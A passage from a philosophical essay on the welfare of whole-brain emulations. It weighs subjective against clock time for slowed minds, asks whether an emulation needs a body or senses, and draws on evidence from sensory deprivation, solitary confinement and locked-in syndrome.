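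Mogensen's other suggestion is that we are briefly unconscious between frames. Suppose that each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y milliseconds, so that pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. If the frames came faster, the pain could fill more of the gaps, but it could never fill more than all of the time. The most that a higher frame rate could multiply the pain by is therefore

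(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If x were 40 and y were 60, the limit would be 2.5. For a fast emulation's pain to be a million times worse than ours per second of clock time, we would have to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen also says that this explanation relies on clock time, because the pain is worse only in that it takes up more of each second. *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with noticing that the limit would not apply if frames took no time at all, since any number of them could then fit into a second.

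The limit applies only to speeding up. If the frames come less often, at k times the original rate, and each moment of pain still lasts x milliseconds, pain fills kx/(x + y) of the time. At k = 1/1000, each clock hour contains a thousandth as much pain, as the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time implies. But if the moments of pain stretch along with the gaps, pain fills the same share of the time as before, and the whole toothache lasts a thousand times as long by the clock. So on the frame theory, even someone who measures pain by clock time needs to know whether slowing an emulation stretches its experiences or only the gaps between them.

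### Simone and her copies

Mogensen details a thought experiment that convinces many people that welfare depends on subjective time. Tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system from her birth to her death. People later use the recordings to simulate her life several times at different speeds, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Every copy has the same experiences, so it seems natural to think these add the same amount to each copy's welfare. If that is right, the clock time an experience takes doesn't affect how much it adds to welfare.

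Mogensen thinks it begs the question to argue that the fast and slow copies' experiences are equally good because the copies couldn't tell them apart. To check whether they could, we need to match moments in one life with moments in the other. If we match them by the clock, ten minutes after the start the fast copy may be a teenager while the slow one is still a newborn, and their experiences are easy to tell apart. If we match them by subjective age, the experiences are the same, but we have assumed that subjective time is the right way to compare them.

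Mogensen argues that one experience can be worse than another even if their moments can be matched one to one so that each pair feels alike. The example is a very simple mind whose memory reaches back only a few milliseconds. In one case, it feels a steady pain for exactly one second and then ceases to exist. In another, it feels the same pain for two seconds. The two-second pain is surely worse, even though we can match each time t in the shorter pain with the time 2t in the longer one, and the mind could not tell the paired moments apart.

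This is a good objection to the argument from indistinguishability, but a supporter of subjective time can agree that the longer pain is worse. At ordinary speed, two seconds of pain take twice as much brain activity as one second, so they contain twice as much subjective time. The example would count against her view only if the longer pain were the shorter one run at half speed, and then it is no longer obvious that the longer pain is worse.

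Another argument for treating Simone's copies alike is that every run performs the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, passes through a sequence of states, and the model does not specify how long each state lasts. If the mind is a computation of this kind, its speed should not affect its experiences or their value.

Mogensen replies that this treats a well-known gap in the model as a fact about the mind. He draws on van Gelder and Port, but he doesn't need their stronger claim that computational models can never handle time. Philosophers who defend such models usually say that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation, so they accept that the models alone leave out timing.

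### Two brains at different speeds

Some critics of Mogensen offer a better argument that doesn't involve computation. Imagine two identical brains in which the same physical events take place, but twice as fast in one as in the other. A headache that lasts half an hour in the faster brain lasts an hour in the slower one. It's hard to believe that the slower headache is twice as bad.

Mogensen's reply to the argument from computation would apply here too. Any description that makes the two brains the same is incomplete, because it leaves out their timing. This is true, but it doesn't show that timing matters to welfare. A doctor could use the timing to work out when each headache will end. But so long as each person's surroundings run at a matching speed, the timing doesn't explain anything that either of them thinks, says or notices. Someone who believes that it makes the headache twice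 as bad should give a reason, and Mogensen doesn't give one. He sees his paper as a challenge to people who rely on felt duration, and doesn't try to prove that clock time is what counts.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* asks whether you would accept half a second of agony in place of a full second if the half second contained a million subjective years. Its author could not accept that trade, and few people would. We can construct a similar choice for slow minds. Suppose you are about to be emulated and must choose between an hour of agony at human speed and one subjective second of the same agony, which the machine will take two hours to run. If clock time determined how bad the agony was, the single second would be twice as bad. But you would experience only a second of it, and most people would surely choose that.

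These reactions are evidence but not proof. According to the thesis, it is difficult to find a principle behind them, because people who count by clock time and people who count by subjective time can agree about how bad each moment is and disagree only about how to add the moments up.

Relativity creates another difficulty for people who weigh experiences by clock time. A traveller moving at close to the speed of light ages more slowly than people on Earth, so a headache that lasts an hour by her watch might last a thousand hours by theirs. Mogensen says its objective duration is one hour, the time shown by a clock travelling with her. The emulated woman's headache might also last one hour by her watch and a thousand by the clock in the machine room, but the machine room's clock gives the objective duration because her watch is only simulated. The physical basis for treating the two women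 differently is sound, but it is still strange that it should make the emulated woman's headache a thousand times worse and the traveller's no worse.

Subjective time therefore seems the better measure for a mind that slows down as a whole, though Mogensen is right that some popular arguments for it assume what they are meant to prove.

### Idle time between steps

For emulations, the two measures might agree. When a processor runs at a lower clock rate, each signal still crosses the chip at the usual speed, but the chip waits longer before the next one. If an emulation has experiences only while the chip is working, running her slowly just adds gaps in which she feels nothing.

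Suppose that simulating one subjective second takes 1,000 steps and that the chip needs ten microseconds for each. The chip then works for ten milliseconds in total, whatever the running speed. It is idle 99% of the time at normal speed (k = 1) and 99.999% of the time at a thousandth of that speed (k = 1/1000). A pain that lasts one subjective second takes up ten milliseconds of clock time in both cases, so even someone who measures pain by clock time should say that slowing the emulation has not made the pain worse.

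An emulated person who was repeatedly paused could not notice the gaps. Suber imagines switching an intelligent machine on and off at regular intervals and then asking it whether anything seemed unusual. People can tell that they have been unconscious because waking up feels a certain way, but the machine would resume exactly where it stopped.

This argument works best when an operator has slowed a fast machine on purpose. A supercomputer that needs many seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, by contrast, may be busy throughout, either calculating or moving data around. If experience accompanies all of that work, a slower machine would stretch the experience over more clock time. But if we count by the clock, a chip that did each step in half the time would halve the emulation's pains and pleasures, even though the emulation would pass through exactly the same states. Nobody knows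 which parts of the work, if any, experience accompanies, so we can't yet use clock time to say how much pain any digital emulation has had.

### Why slowing down can't make a good life bad

Much of the question whether a slow life is worth living does not depend on this dispute. Suppose that a life has several periods. The first lasts d₁ subjective hours at a welfare level of v₁, the next lasts d₂ hours at v₂, and so on, with positive levels for good periods and negative ones for bad. If welfare is a matter of value times duration, the total in subjective time is

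W = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …

At a constant running speed k, a period of d subjective hours takes d/k clock hours. Counting in clock hours therefore multiplies every term in the sum by 1/k, so the total becomes W/k. Since k is positive, W and W/k have the same sign.

For example, an emulation might spend ten subjective hours at +2 and five at −3. Her total in subjective time is 20 − 15 = +5. At k = 1/10, the good period takes 100 clock hours and the bad one 50, so her total in clock time is 200 − 150 = +50. If she spent five subjective hours at +2 and ten at −3 instead, the totals would be −20 in subjective time and −200 in clock time.

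A hedonist can therefore tell whether a slow life is above the neutral level without choosing between the two measures. Running the same experiences more slowly than human speed can't make a good life bad or a bad life good. The average per hour doesn't change either, because +5 over 15 hours and +50 over 150 hours both come to a third of a unit.

The same holds for someone who is unsure which measure to use. If she assigns probability p to clock time being the right measure, the expected total is W(1 − p + p/k), and the expression in brackets is always positive.

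The comparisons so far are between the same experiences at different speeds. But a slow emulation is likely to be destroyed after fewer subjective hours than a fast one, so she might miss the best or the worst part of her life.

### Exceptions to the result

The two measures can give different results if a life has to exceed a fixed threshold above neutral. Some people think that no one should create a life unless it would be clearly good, not just barely above zero. Suppose the required total is +20. The life in the example fails with +5 in subjective time but passes with +50 in clock time. An operator who used clock time could get any slightly pleasant life over the threshold by slowing the machine down, without making that life more pleasant for the person living it. This is a good reason to set the threshold in subjective time or as an average per hour.

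Some goods also depend on the world outside the simulation. Shulman and Bostrom note that some goods on objective lists require a person to meet an external standard of success. An emulated woman who wants to help her daughter through an illness can't do so at k = 1/1000, however contented she is, because the illness will probably be over before she has finished reading about it. Slowing her down then changes what happens in her life as well as how long it takes.

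Losses of this kind can make the total negative on one measure and positive on the other. Suppose that failing her daughter counts as a single loss of 8 units, rather than a loss per hour. For the emulation who had ten good hours and five bad ones, the total is then 5 − 8 = −3 in subjective time and, at k = 1/10, 50 − 8 = +42 in clock time.

Desire theories raise a similar problem. Imagine two people who have the same desires and live through the same calendar years, but one has twice as much subjective time. Both want to marry and have children, and both do. It isn't obvious that the faster one has done twice as well. Mogensen cites two desire theorists who do care about duration. Dorsey gives more weight to desires held for longer, and Heathwood thinks it matters how long a person both wants something and has it. To apply these views to an emulation, we would need to know whether to measure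 duration in subjective time or clock time. A person might also have desires about clock time itself, such as wanting to be alive in the year 3000. Running slowly could help her get there, provided the machine lasted.

Finally, the result assumes that k is constant. Suppose an operator runs the ten good hours at human speed but slows the five bad ones to k = 1/10. Her total is still +5 in subjective time, but it is 20 − 150 = −130 in clock time. If clock time is the right measure, the operator has made her life bad overall without her being able to notice any difference.

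If parts of her brain were slowed by different amounts, however, so that touch lagged behind sight or fear lingered after her thoughts had moved on, her experiences themselves would change. She might be confused or frightened in ways she would never have been at human speed, and we could not calculate how good or bad her new life was from her old experiences.

### Cheap happiness and cheap suffering

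The choice of measure rarely affects whether the total is positive or negative, but it greatly affects the total's size. The next table shows how much of an emulation's life $10 would buy at the earlier prices of $10 per subjective hour for computing and one cent per clock hour for memory.

| Running speed | Clock hours for $10 | Subjective hours for $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
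| 1/100 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1/1000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1/10,000 | 909 | 0.09 |

If clock time is the right measure, $10 buys 500 times as much happiness at k = 1/1000 as at human speed. The cost of memory keeps $10 from ever buying 1,000 clock hours, but a charity that measured happiness by clock time should still fill its computers with contented minds that run so slowly they rarely reach a new thought. If subjective time is the right measure, slowing a mind to k = 1/1000 halves the happiness that $10 buys.

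Slow running also shortens suffering as the emulation experiences it. Suppose that a fault in a simulated body causes constant pain, and nobody checks the machine from Friday evening until Sunday evening. At k = 1/1000, the emulated woman experiences just under three minutes of pain, but by clock time she suffers for 48 hours. Slow running therefore protects her from a negligent operator only if suffering is measured in subjective time.

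Extreme slowness raises a problem for people who measure pain by clock time. If a machine computes one step every century and pain fills the time between steps, each step brings a hundred years of pain. But if the operator switches the machine off, the pain presumably ends. The amount of pain in each clock hour would therefore stay the same as the speed k approached zero, then drop suddenly to zero when k reached zero. Suber wonders whether an intelligent program could be sentient while its disk lay in a drawer. Most people would say that it could not, and it's hard to see why taking one step every hundred years should be so different. Someone could avoid this result by saying that experience stops below some minimum speed, but she would then have to say what that speed is and why.

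Even a small chance that clock time matters could greatly affect a cautious operator's decisions. If she thinks the chance is 10%, then for a mind running at k = 1/1000, she should expect one subjective hour of pain to be as bad as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1000 = 100.9 hours at normal speed. Some people will doubt that a view she thinks is probably false should affect her decisions so much. The same calculation also raises the expected value of slow happiness by the same factor.

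As a precaution, an operator could run an emulation as fast as the hardware allows whenever she has to go through something painful, such as repairs to a faulty simulated body. This would spare her almost all of the pain if what matters is how long it lasts in clock time, and would make no difference to her if what matters is subjective time. It would probably cost less, too.

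## Whether a mind needs a body or senses

A faulty simulated body could cause an emulation pain, so a team might think it safer to leave the body out. The emulated brain would still have all its neurons. But much of a living brain's activity goes into sensing and controlling a body, which this emulation would not have.

### What a brain gets from a body

A bodiless emulation would most obviously lose the five senses, but it would also lose feedback from movement. When you reach for a cup, your muscles and joints signal where your arm is, your view of the cup changes as you lean forward, and your brain uses both to correct the movement. The emulation would also lose interoception, the sense of the body's inner state, including hunger, heartbeat and the need to breathe.

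Hormones reach the brain through the blood. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, give the example of blood sugar. The brain makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, which helps to raise the sugar level and then acts on receptors in the brain that regulate the process. An emulation doesn't need sugar, but her copied brain would still have the receptors and would respond to whatever cortisol level the software supplied.

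The team therefore can't leave the inputs blank, because a missing signal can also carry information. If the software signaled to her brain that carbon dioxide was building up in her blood, she might feel that she was suffocating, with no lungs to relieve the feeling. The team would have to pick a value for every such signal, perhaps copying those of a healthy person at rest. She would then have a very crude simulated body but no senses.

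Sandberg and Bostrom included a simulated body and environment in their 2008 roadmap for reasons like these. They thought an emulation might run briefly without either, but that a human emulation would eventually need a body and communication, partly because people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop mental deficits within days. They distinguished an adequate body, which gives the brain enough information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels much like the original. Early experiments would need only adequate bodies and surroundings, but a person might need convincing surroundings for her long-term well-being, because she could find merely adequate ones confining.

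Leaving the body out would rarely save much computing power. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating the muscles would take about 10^14 operations per second at human speed, and photorealistic vision and the sounds of a small room would bring the total to roughly 10^15. That matches their lowest estimate for the brain, so at worst the body and its surroundings would double the computing power needed. If the brain needed 10^18, they would add about 0.1%.

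Some shortcuts in scanning would also be cruel. Scanning only the brain would lose the movement skills stored in the spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a generic cord might adapt to the brain, but that the emulation could be almost paralysed for subjective months while it adapted. At k = 1/1000, three subjective months take 250 years of clock time. The human cord has only about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain, so there is little reason not to scan it.

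### Bodies for simulated worms and flies

Researchers have been giving simulated nervous systems simple bodies for two decades. A 2005 model of the worm *C. elegans* represented its body as a chain of rigid links, with simulated motor neurons controlling the joints. A later project, OpenWorm, worked with the animal's 302 neurons, according to The Decoder. In December 2024 a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, which connects a model of the worm's neurons to a soft body that wriggles through simulated fluid towards food.

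The most ambitious attempt so far is Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined a published brain model with a published 87-joint body model that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, translates the output of a few neurons into movement and calculates what the fly senses next. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust gathers on them, then carries on and feeds.

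This loop between brain and body is real but limited. Over a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to the rest of its nervous system, and Eon uses only a handful of them. These set things like speed and direction, and a separate program, trained to imitate walking flies, moves the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each sensation excites the brain and how strongly the brain affects the body. The fly's vision has little effect on its behavior. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the fly approaches food without being hungry.

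These shortcuts are reasonable for a fly model, but in an emulated person, a badly chosen link between a simulated hand and the brain could make every touch painful.

### The case that experience needs a body

In a familiar thought experiment, surgeons keep a living brain in a vat while a supercomputer feeds its nerves the signals a body would send. Most philosophers who use the story assume the brain's experiences would continue as before. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the vat would have to do.

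A vat that kept a brain alive would have to send more blood to whichever part of the brain was busy and keep sugar, salts and water within narrow limits. Since the brain's needs change with its activity from moment to moment, the brain and the vat would have to regulate each other. To reproduce ordinary sight, the equipment would have to stimulate each fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements that the brain commanded. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any vat able to do all this would be a substitute body.

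They also draw on the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who trace our most basic sense of self to how the brain monitors and regulates the body. If that is right, the process that makes someone conscious might loop through both the brain and the body.

It is hard to tell whether the body is part of what produces experience or only keeps the brain running, as a power station keeps a television running. Cosmelli and Thompson admit that nobody has a clear way to distinguish these roles, and they offer their conclusion as a default assumption. Emulation also removes much of what the vat has to provide, because simulated neurons need no oxygen and produce no waste. That leaves the signals between brain and body, which a simulated body could send and receive.

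*Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011) makes a stronger claim, that consciousness requires a living body. Anil Seth argues similarly against conscious computers. He thinks the brain's basic job is to keep a living body within the limits it can survive, and that experience grows out of the brain's predictions about that body. Living cells constantly rebuild themselves, down to their chemistry, while a computer running a model of a cell does not. If experience depends on life in this literal sense, giving an emulation a simulated or robotic body would not make it conscious, so the argument gives no special reason to worry about bodiless emulations.

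In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) accept that emulations could have experiences but argue that they would still need bodies, robotic or simulated. The brain maps the body and its surroundings even in regions that we associate with planning and memory, so we can't separate a thinking part of the brain from a part that runs the body. Our abstract ideas may also come from bodily ones. On this account, we describe share prices as "going up" because as children we watched water rise in a cup.

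This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. It suggests that human thought needs the brain regions that deal with the body, and a whole brain emulation would include those regions. The emulated woman of fifty would also have decades of physical experience from before her scan, such as watching cups fill up. We don't know how well those regions would keep working after years of disuse.

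*Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* raises a more general doubt about whether studying bodily processes makes any progress on the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience. If experience is as hard to explain by looking at the body as by looking at the brain, then the difficulty of explaining it is no reason to think a mind needs a body.

### Dreams and pure thinkers

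Dreams show that the brain can produce rich experience without matching input from outside. A dreamer can see a street and run down it while lying still with eyes shut, noticing almost nothing nearby. But a dreamer has a heartbeat, breath and hormones, and dreams draw on years of waking perception, so they are better evidence that a mind can do without current senses than that it can do without a body.

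Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes much further. He challenges the thesis that a being can think only if it has, at some time, had the capacity to sense. He describes pure thinkers, which think but have never sensed anything and can't even form mental images. He takes the idea from philosophers such as Avicenna, who in the eleventh century imagined a man created fully formed in empty space, seeing nothing, with his limbs spread so that they didn't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

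Chalmers argues that a mind could think without senses. We can coherently imagine such a mind proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and he holds that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless something undermines the inference. He then considers theories that might undermine it. One is that all concepts are partly made of sensory representations. That is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*, and Chalmers reads current research as favouring non-sensory representations in mathematics. He also considers theories that tie thought to the environment, the body or action, and argues that in each case the evidence supports a link for some thoughts but not all.

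On his account, a pure thinker could reason about numbers, logic and causes, and could think "I exist" or wonder whether anyone else did. It could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, except by description. Its picture of the outside world would contain only structure, like a set of equations with nothing to fill them in.

People who doubt that imagination is a guide to possibility will not find this decisive, and Chalmers calls his own arguments far from conclusive. He also thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. If so, an emulated newborn without senses might never develop it either.

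The bodiless woman is in a far better position than either. She remembers red and her daughter's face, and if her brain works normally she can still picture them. Even if the thesis that Chalmers attacks were true, she could think, because it requires only that she once had senses.

### Cortex cut off from the world

In 2020 Seth, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", streams of experience that sensory signals don't shape and behaviour can't reveal. They considered brains kept alive outside the skull, clumps of laboratory-grown brain tissue, and patients who have had a hemispherotomy.

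Surgeons treat some people with severe epilepsy, mostly children, by cutting the connections between the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain. They leave the disconnected tissue in place with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the disconnected one.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used scalp electrodes to compare the two sides in ten awake children, before and after surgery. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of a large part of one. Bayne, Seth and Massimini were among the researchers. They removed epileptic activity from the recordings and measured how the power P of the remaining brain waves falls as their frequency f rises, which is roughly

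P(f) = A·f^β

where A is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is usually negative. At β = −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and at β = −3 it cuts it to an eighth. A more negative exponent means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

After surgery, the isolated cortex produced strong waves slower than two cycles per second. Its spectral exponent fell to values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state, while activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness. The pattern lasted for years. Colombo and colleagues treat this as only provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness, because people sometimes report experiences after deep sleep, when slow waves are also strong.

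Brain scans are harder to interpret. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) found that the isolated hemisphere kept its networks but resembled the brains of patients in a minimally conscious state. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people at rest to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. Only eight isolated hemispheres were intact enough to analyse. In these, activity in parts of the network still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people, although the network's usual tendency to become less active when other regions become more active was weaker.

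For now, the electrical recordings are the better evidence on whether a sealed-off hemisphere is aware, and they count against awareness. The survival of a network for daydreaming in such a hemisphere is some evidence for it. But Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, and Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can also persist in coma and general anaesthesia.

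The surgery separates the cortex from the senses and also from the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep it awake. An emulation of a whole brain would keep the cortex, thalamus and brainstem connected. The patients' isolated tissue was also diseased, and it still received hormones through the blood. These studies show what happens to cortex without the rest of the brain, so they don't show that a bodiless emulation would be unconscious too. Nobody has recorded a whole human brain without a body.

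### What a bodiless life could contain

If the bodiless woman is conscious, the next question is whether she has anything to live for. She could recall a holiday, compose a tune, work on a proof or pray. But she would have to work on the proof without paper, and no one else would hear the tune.

For a hedonist, whether a life without a body or senses is worth living depends on how it feels. A person can enjoy a memory or a good idea without any obvious help from her senses. But William James argued in the nineteenth century that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, so fear without a pounding heart or tense muscles would hardly be fear. If he was right, and nothing in an emulated brain could imitate those changes, an emulated person without a body might lose most of her emotions, good and bad. Chalmers quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who thinks a mind without a body would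 feel "neither pain, nor pleasure". He agrees that being a pure thinker probably "would not be much fun".

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers calls such minds philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan is conscious and may care about science or about helping others, but never feels anything good or bad. If the bodiless woman became one, every period of her life would have a welfare level of zero, and hedonists would have to call her life neither good nor bad for her, however much she thought or achieved.

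Chalmers thinks Vulcans would still matter morally and that it would be seriously wrong to kill them for convenience. In *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), the philosopher Luke Roelofs suggests that this is because a being's moral status depends on whether it has conscious states that motivate it, even if they don't feel pleasant. A Vulcan who wants to finish a proof has such states, while a creature that only registers colours and cares about nothing has none. Hedonists can reply that we find it hard to imagine wanting something without imagining some pleasure in getting it, so our sympathy for Vulcans may rest on feelings we have mistakenly imagined them having.

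She might lose most of her pleasures but keep her loneliness, which would be worse than becoming a Vulcan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she spends six hours of each subjective day absorbed in thought at a welfare level of +2, and ten hours lonely at −1. Her daily total is 12 − 10 = +2. If she is absorbed for only four hours and lonely for twelve, the total is 8 − 12 = −4. A small change in how well she can occupy herself therefore decides whether a hedonist should call her life good, and the team could not tell from outside whether her total was positive or negative without learning to read her brain.

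Desire theories give a mixed answer. She wants to hold her children and can't, so that desire will go unsatisfied for as long as she has it. Her desire for them to be happy could be satisfied without her ever knowing, and on the simplest desire theories this would make her life go better. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, because her children's happiness would not affect anything she experienced or did. If a desire theory counts only desires about her own life, or only those she knows have been satisfied, little besides her private projects could make her life go better.

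On an objective list theory, her life could still contain some knowledge and perhaps achievement. She could prove a theorem, although she might make less progress than she would have with a pencil. She could not make friends or keep up the friendships she had, which is a heavy loss on the usual lists. If the list includes only goods that people enjoy, a Vulcan would have none of them.

Conversation would change most of these answers. Chalmers describes a pure thinker that can send and receive language but has no other senses. It could learn science and history from other people and think about particular individuals. If the bodiless woman ran at roughly human speed, she could use such a link to talk to her daughter.

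But it might be easier to let her hear speech than to put words directly into her thoughts. Linssen and Lemmens explain that the signals in nerves between the brain and the body are simple and fairly well understood, unlike those deep inside the brain. A team could send speech along her simulated auditory nerve. To bypass her hearing, they would have to know how her brain represents words.

### Whether a simulated body is enough

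A simulated body would restore touch, movement and company, but some people would call the resulting life an illusion. The best-known argument of this sort is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You choose any experiences you like for the next two years, then float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone in the tank is neither brave nor kind. His third objection was that the machine limits us to a reality no deeper than people can make.

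The experience machine is a problem for hedonism, but emulations in a shared simulation are not living in one. Suppose the slow woman with companions writes a novel. No one has scripted it, so she has to find the words herself and may fail. Her readers are other emulations with their own experiences, and the book might move or bore them. If she is unkind to one of them, she hurts a real person. She can be brave or cowardly when the operator threatens to close the site, and she can know all along that she lives in a computer, so Nozick's first two objections hardly apply to her.

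In *Reality+*, Chalmers similarly argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data, and that people who meet in a virtual world really do things together, so a life there can be fully meaningful. His conclusion doesn't need such disputable claims about objects. Someone could deny that a virtual table is a real table and still accept that the conversation across it was real.

Nozick's third objection is stronger. Programmers designed the rain that falls on the emulated woman's garden, and if she wanted to go back to the garden she had planted, a replica does not satisfy that desire. But many people already spend most of their lives in surroundings that other people designed, and we don't usually think this makes their lives not worth living. Her choice also differs from the one Nozick offered. His customers would give up an ordinary life to enter the machine, but she has no biological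 body to go back to, and a robot would be of little use to her at k = 1/1000.

An operator could still turn a simulation into something much closer to an experience machine. The slow woman who lives alone might be given a daughter who answers at once, is always affectionate and is a program that feels nothing. Her life would seem to her to go well, and according to hedonism it would. But she would lack the friendship she thought she had, and her desire to know how her daughter was doing would go unsatisfied every day without her noticing.

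Even a simulation that does not deceive its inhabitants can make them miserable if its quality is poor. Linssen and Lemmens report that delays between moving and feeling the movement, or a mismatch between where people see and feel an object, spoil the sense of being present in a virtual body. They expect that someone with a clumsy body and little to do in it might feel a kind of claustrophobia. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested that emulations might find simple virtual worlds too boring and need richer ones.

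Designers would not have to copy the physical world perfectly. Sandberg and Bostrom report that people often fail to notice when an object they aren't paying attention to changes length by a fifth. Even a crude simulated body would let an emulated woman complain to the operator that her coffee had no taste or that her left hand hurt. Without a body, she could not tell anyone what was wrong.

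## Evidence from people who are isolated, paralysed or slowed

People have lived without company, varied sensation or the power to move, and many have described what it was like. Nobody has lived without a body, so these people's experiences are the nearest human evidence on what the bodiless woman would go through. There is much less evidence about slowness.

### Isolation chambers and flotation tanks

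In 1951, researchers at McGill University, led by the psychologist Donald Hebb, began studying what happens to people who have almost nothing to see, hear or do. They partly wanted to understand brainwashing. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, students earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore translucent goggles that let them see only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves to dull touch. Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954), in *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, reported that the students hallucinated, did worse at intellectual tasks and could not stand the conditions for long.

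The students were paid volunteers who could leave, so their distress is unlikely to be just a reaction to captivity. They also kept more sensation than a bodiless mind would have, since the goggles let in light and they could feel the bed.

Flotation tanks take away more, yet people often enjoy them. The user floats in salty water at about skin temperature, usually in darkness and silence. *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018) tested a one-hour float on 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders, 46 of whom were also depressed. The tank minimized light, sound, smell, taste, touch and the pull of gravity. In earlier studies of such patients, a single session eased anxiety and depression for more than two days, according to *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (2024).

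That trial assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions, either in a pool or in a reclining chair. Those who floated for an hour every week attended 85% of their sessions, and those who could choose how long and how often to float attended 89%. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, offered twelve floats to 25 people with generalized anxiety and put another 25 on a waiting list.

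These studies are weak evidence that floating cures anything, because Feinstein and colleagues didn't compare it with a placebo or with no treatment, and Jonsson and Kjellgren's participants knew whether they were getting it. But anxious people probably wouldn't keep coming back if an hour with very little sensation were horrible in itself.

The most likely reason for the difference is duration. A floater knows the session will end within the hour, usually comes hoping to feel better, and can get out. The McGill students could leave too, but they had to stay to earn their money, and while they stayed they could expect only more of the same. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor matters.

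If duration matters, it should be measured in the emulation's subjective time. Suppose engineers need a month to repair a simulated body. At k = 1/1000, the woman would spend about 43 subjective minutes without senses, less than a float session. She might not mind if she had agreed to it and knew when it would end. At human speed, she would face a month of something the McGill students could not stand for long. The bodiless woman, by contrast, has no end to look forward to at either speed.

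### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement keep their bodies and senses but lose most of their company and nearly all control over their day. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (2025) reviewed five studies of prisoners isolated as punishment, covering 171,300 inmates in total. Isolated prisoners were more distressed than the general prison population, more likely to need psychiatric services and more likely to harm themselves. The risk of self-harm was higher still for those who already had a mental disorder.

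The review also quotes a meta-analysis of several kinds of solitary confinement, which measured the effect as

d = (mean score of isolated prisoners − mean score of other prisoners) / standard deviation

Isolated prisoners had worse mood symptoms than other prisoners, with an effect size (d) of 0.41 and a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.64. The effect size was 0.35 for psychotic symptoms and 0.38 for aggression. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means that the average isolated prisoner has worse mood symptoms than about 66% of prisoners who are not isolated.

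This effect is smaller than many people would expect, perhaps partly because the comparison group was also in prison. An average can also hide severe harm to a minority. But prisons may be more likely to isolate people who are already unwell, which would make solitary confinement look more harmful than it is. Isolated prisoners also lose exercise and work, so we can't attribute all of the harm to loneliness.

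The bodiless woman at human speed would have even less company than these prisoners, who at least see guards. The slow woman who lives alone, however, can write letters and hardly has to wait for the replies. If she spends ten subjective minutes on each letter and sleeps eight hours a night, she and her daughter could exchange about 900 letters over thirty years of the daughter's life, which the mother would experience as eleven days of almost continuous correspondence. Whenever the mother slept, the daughter would hear nothing for eleven months.

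She would miss her daughter's voice and touch, and within a few subjective weeks everyone she had known would be dead. Her main problem would be bereavement, which research on solitary confinement doesn't measure.

### Life with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, usually because of a brainstem stroke. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to answer questions or pick out letters. They still have bodies, but they have lost much of what a body lets people do.

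Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. They had been locked in for a median of eight years. About half had recovered some speech, and 70% could move a limb a little.

They rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period they remembered from before the syndrome. Forty-seven people gave ratings of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. So most were doing fairly well, but a large minority were miserable.

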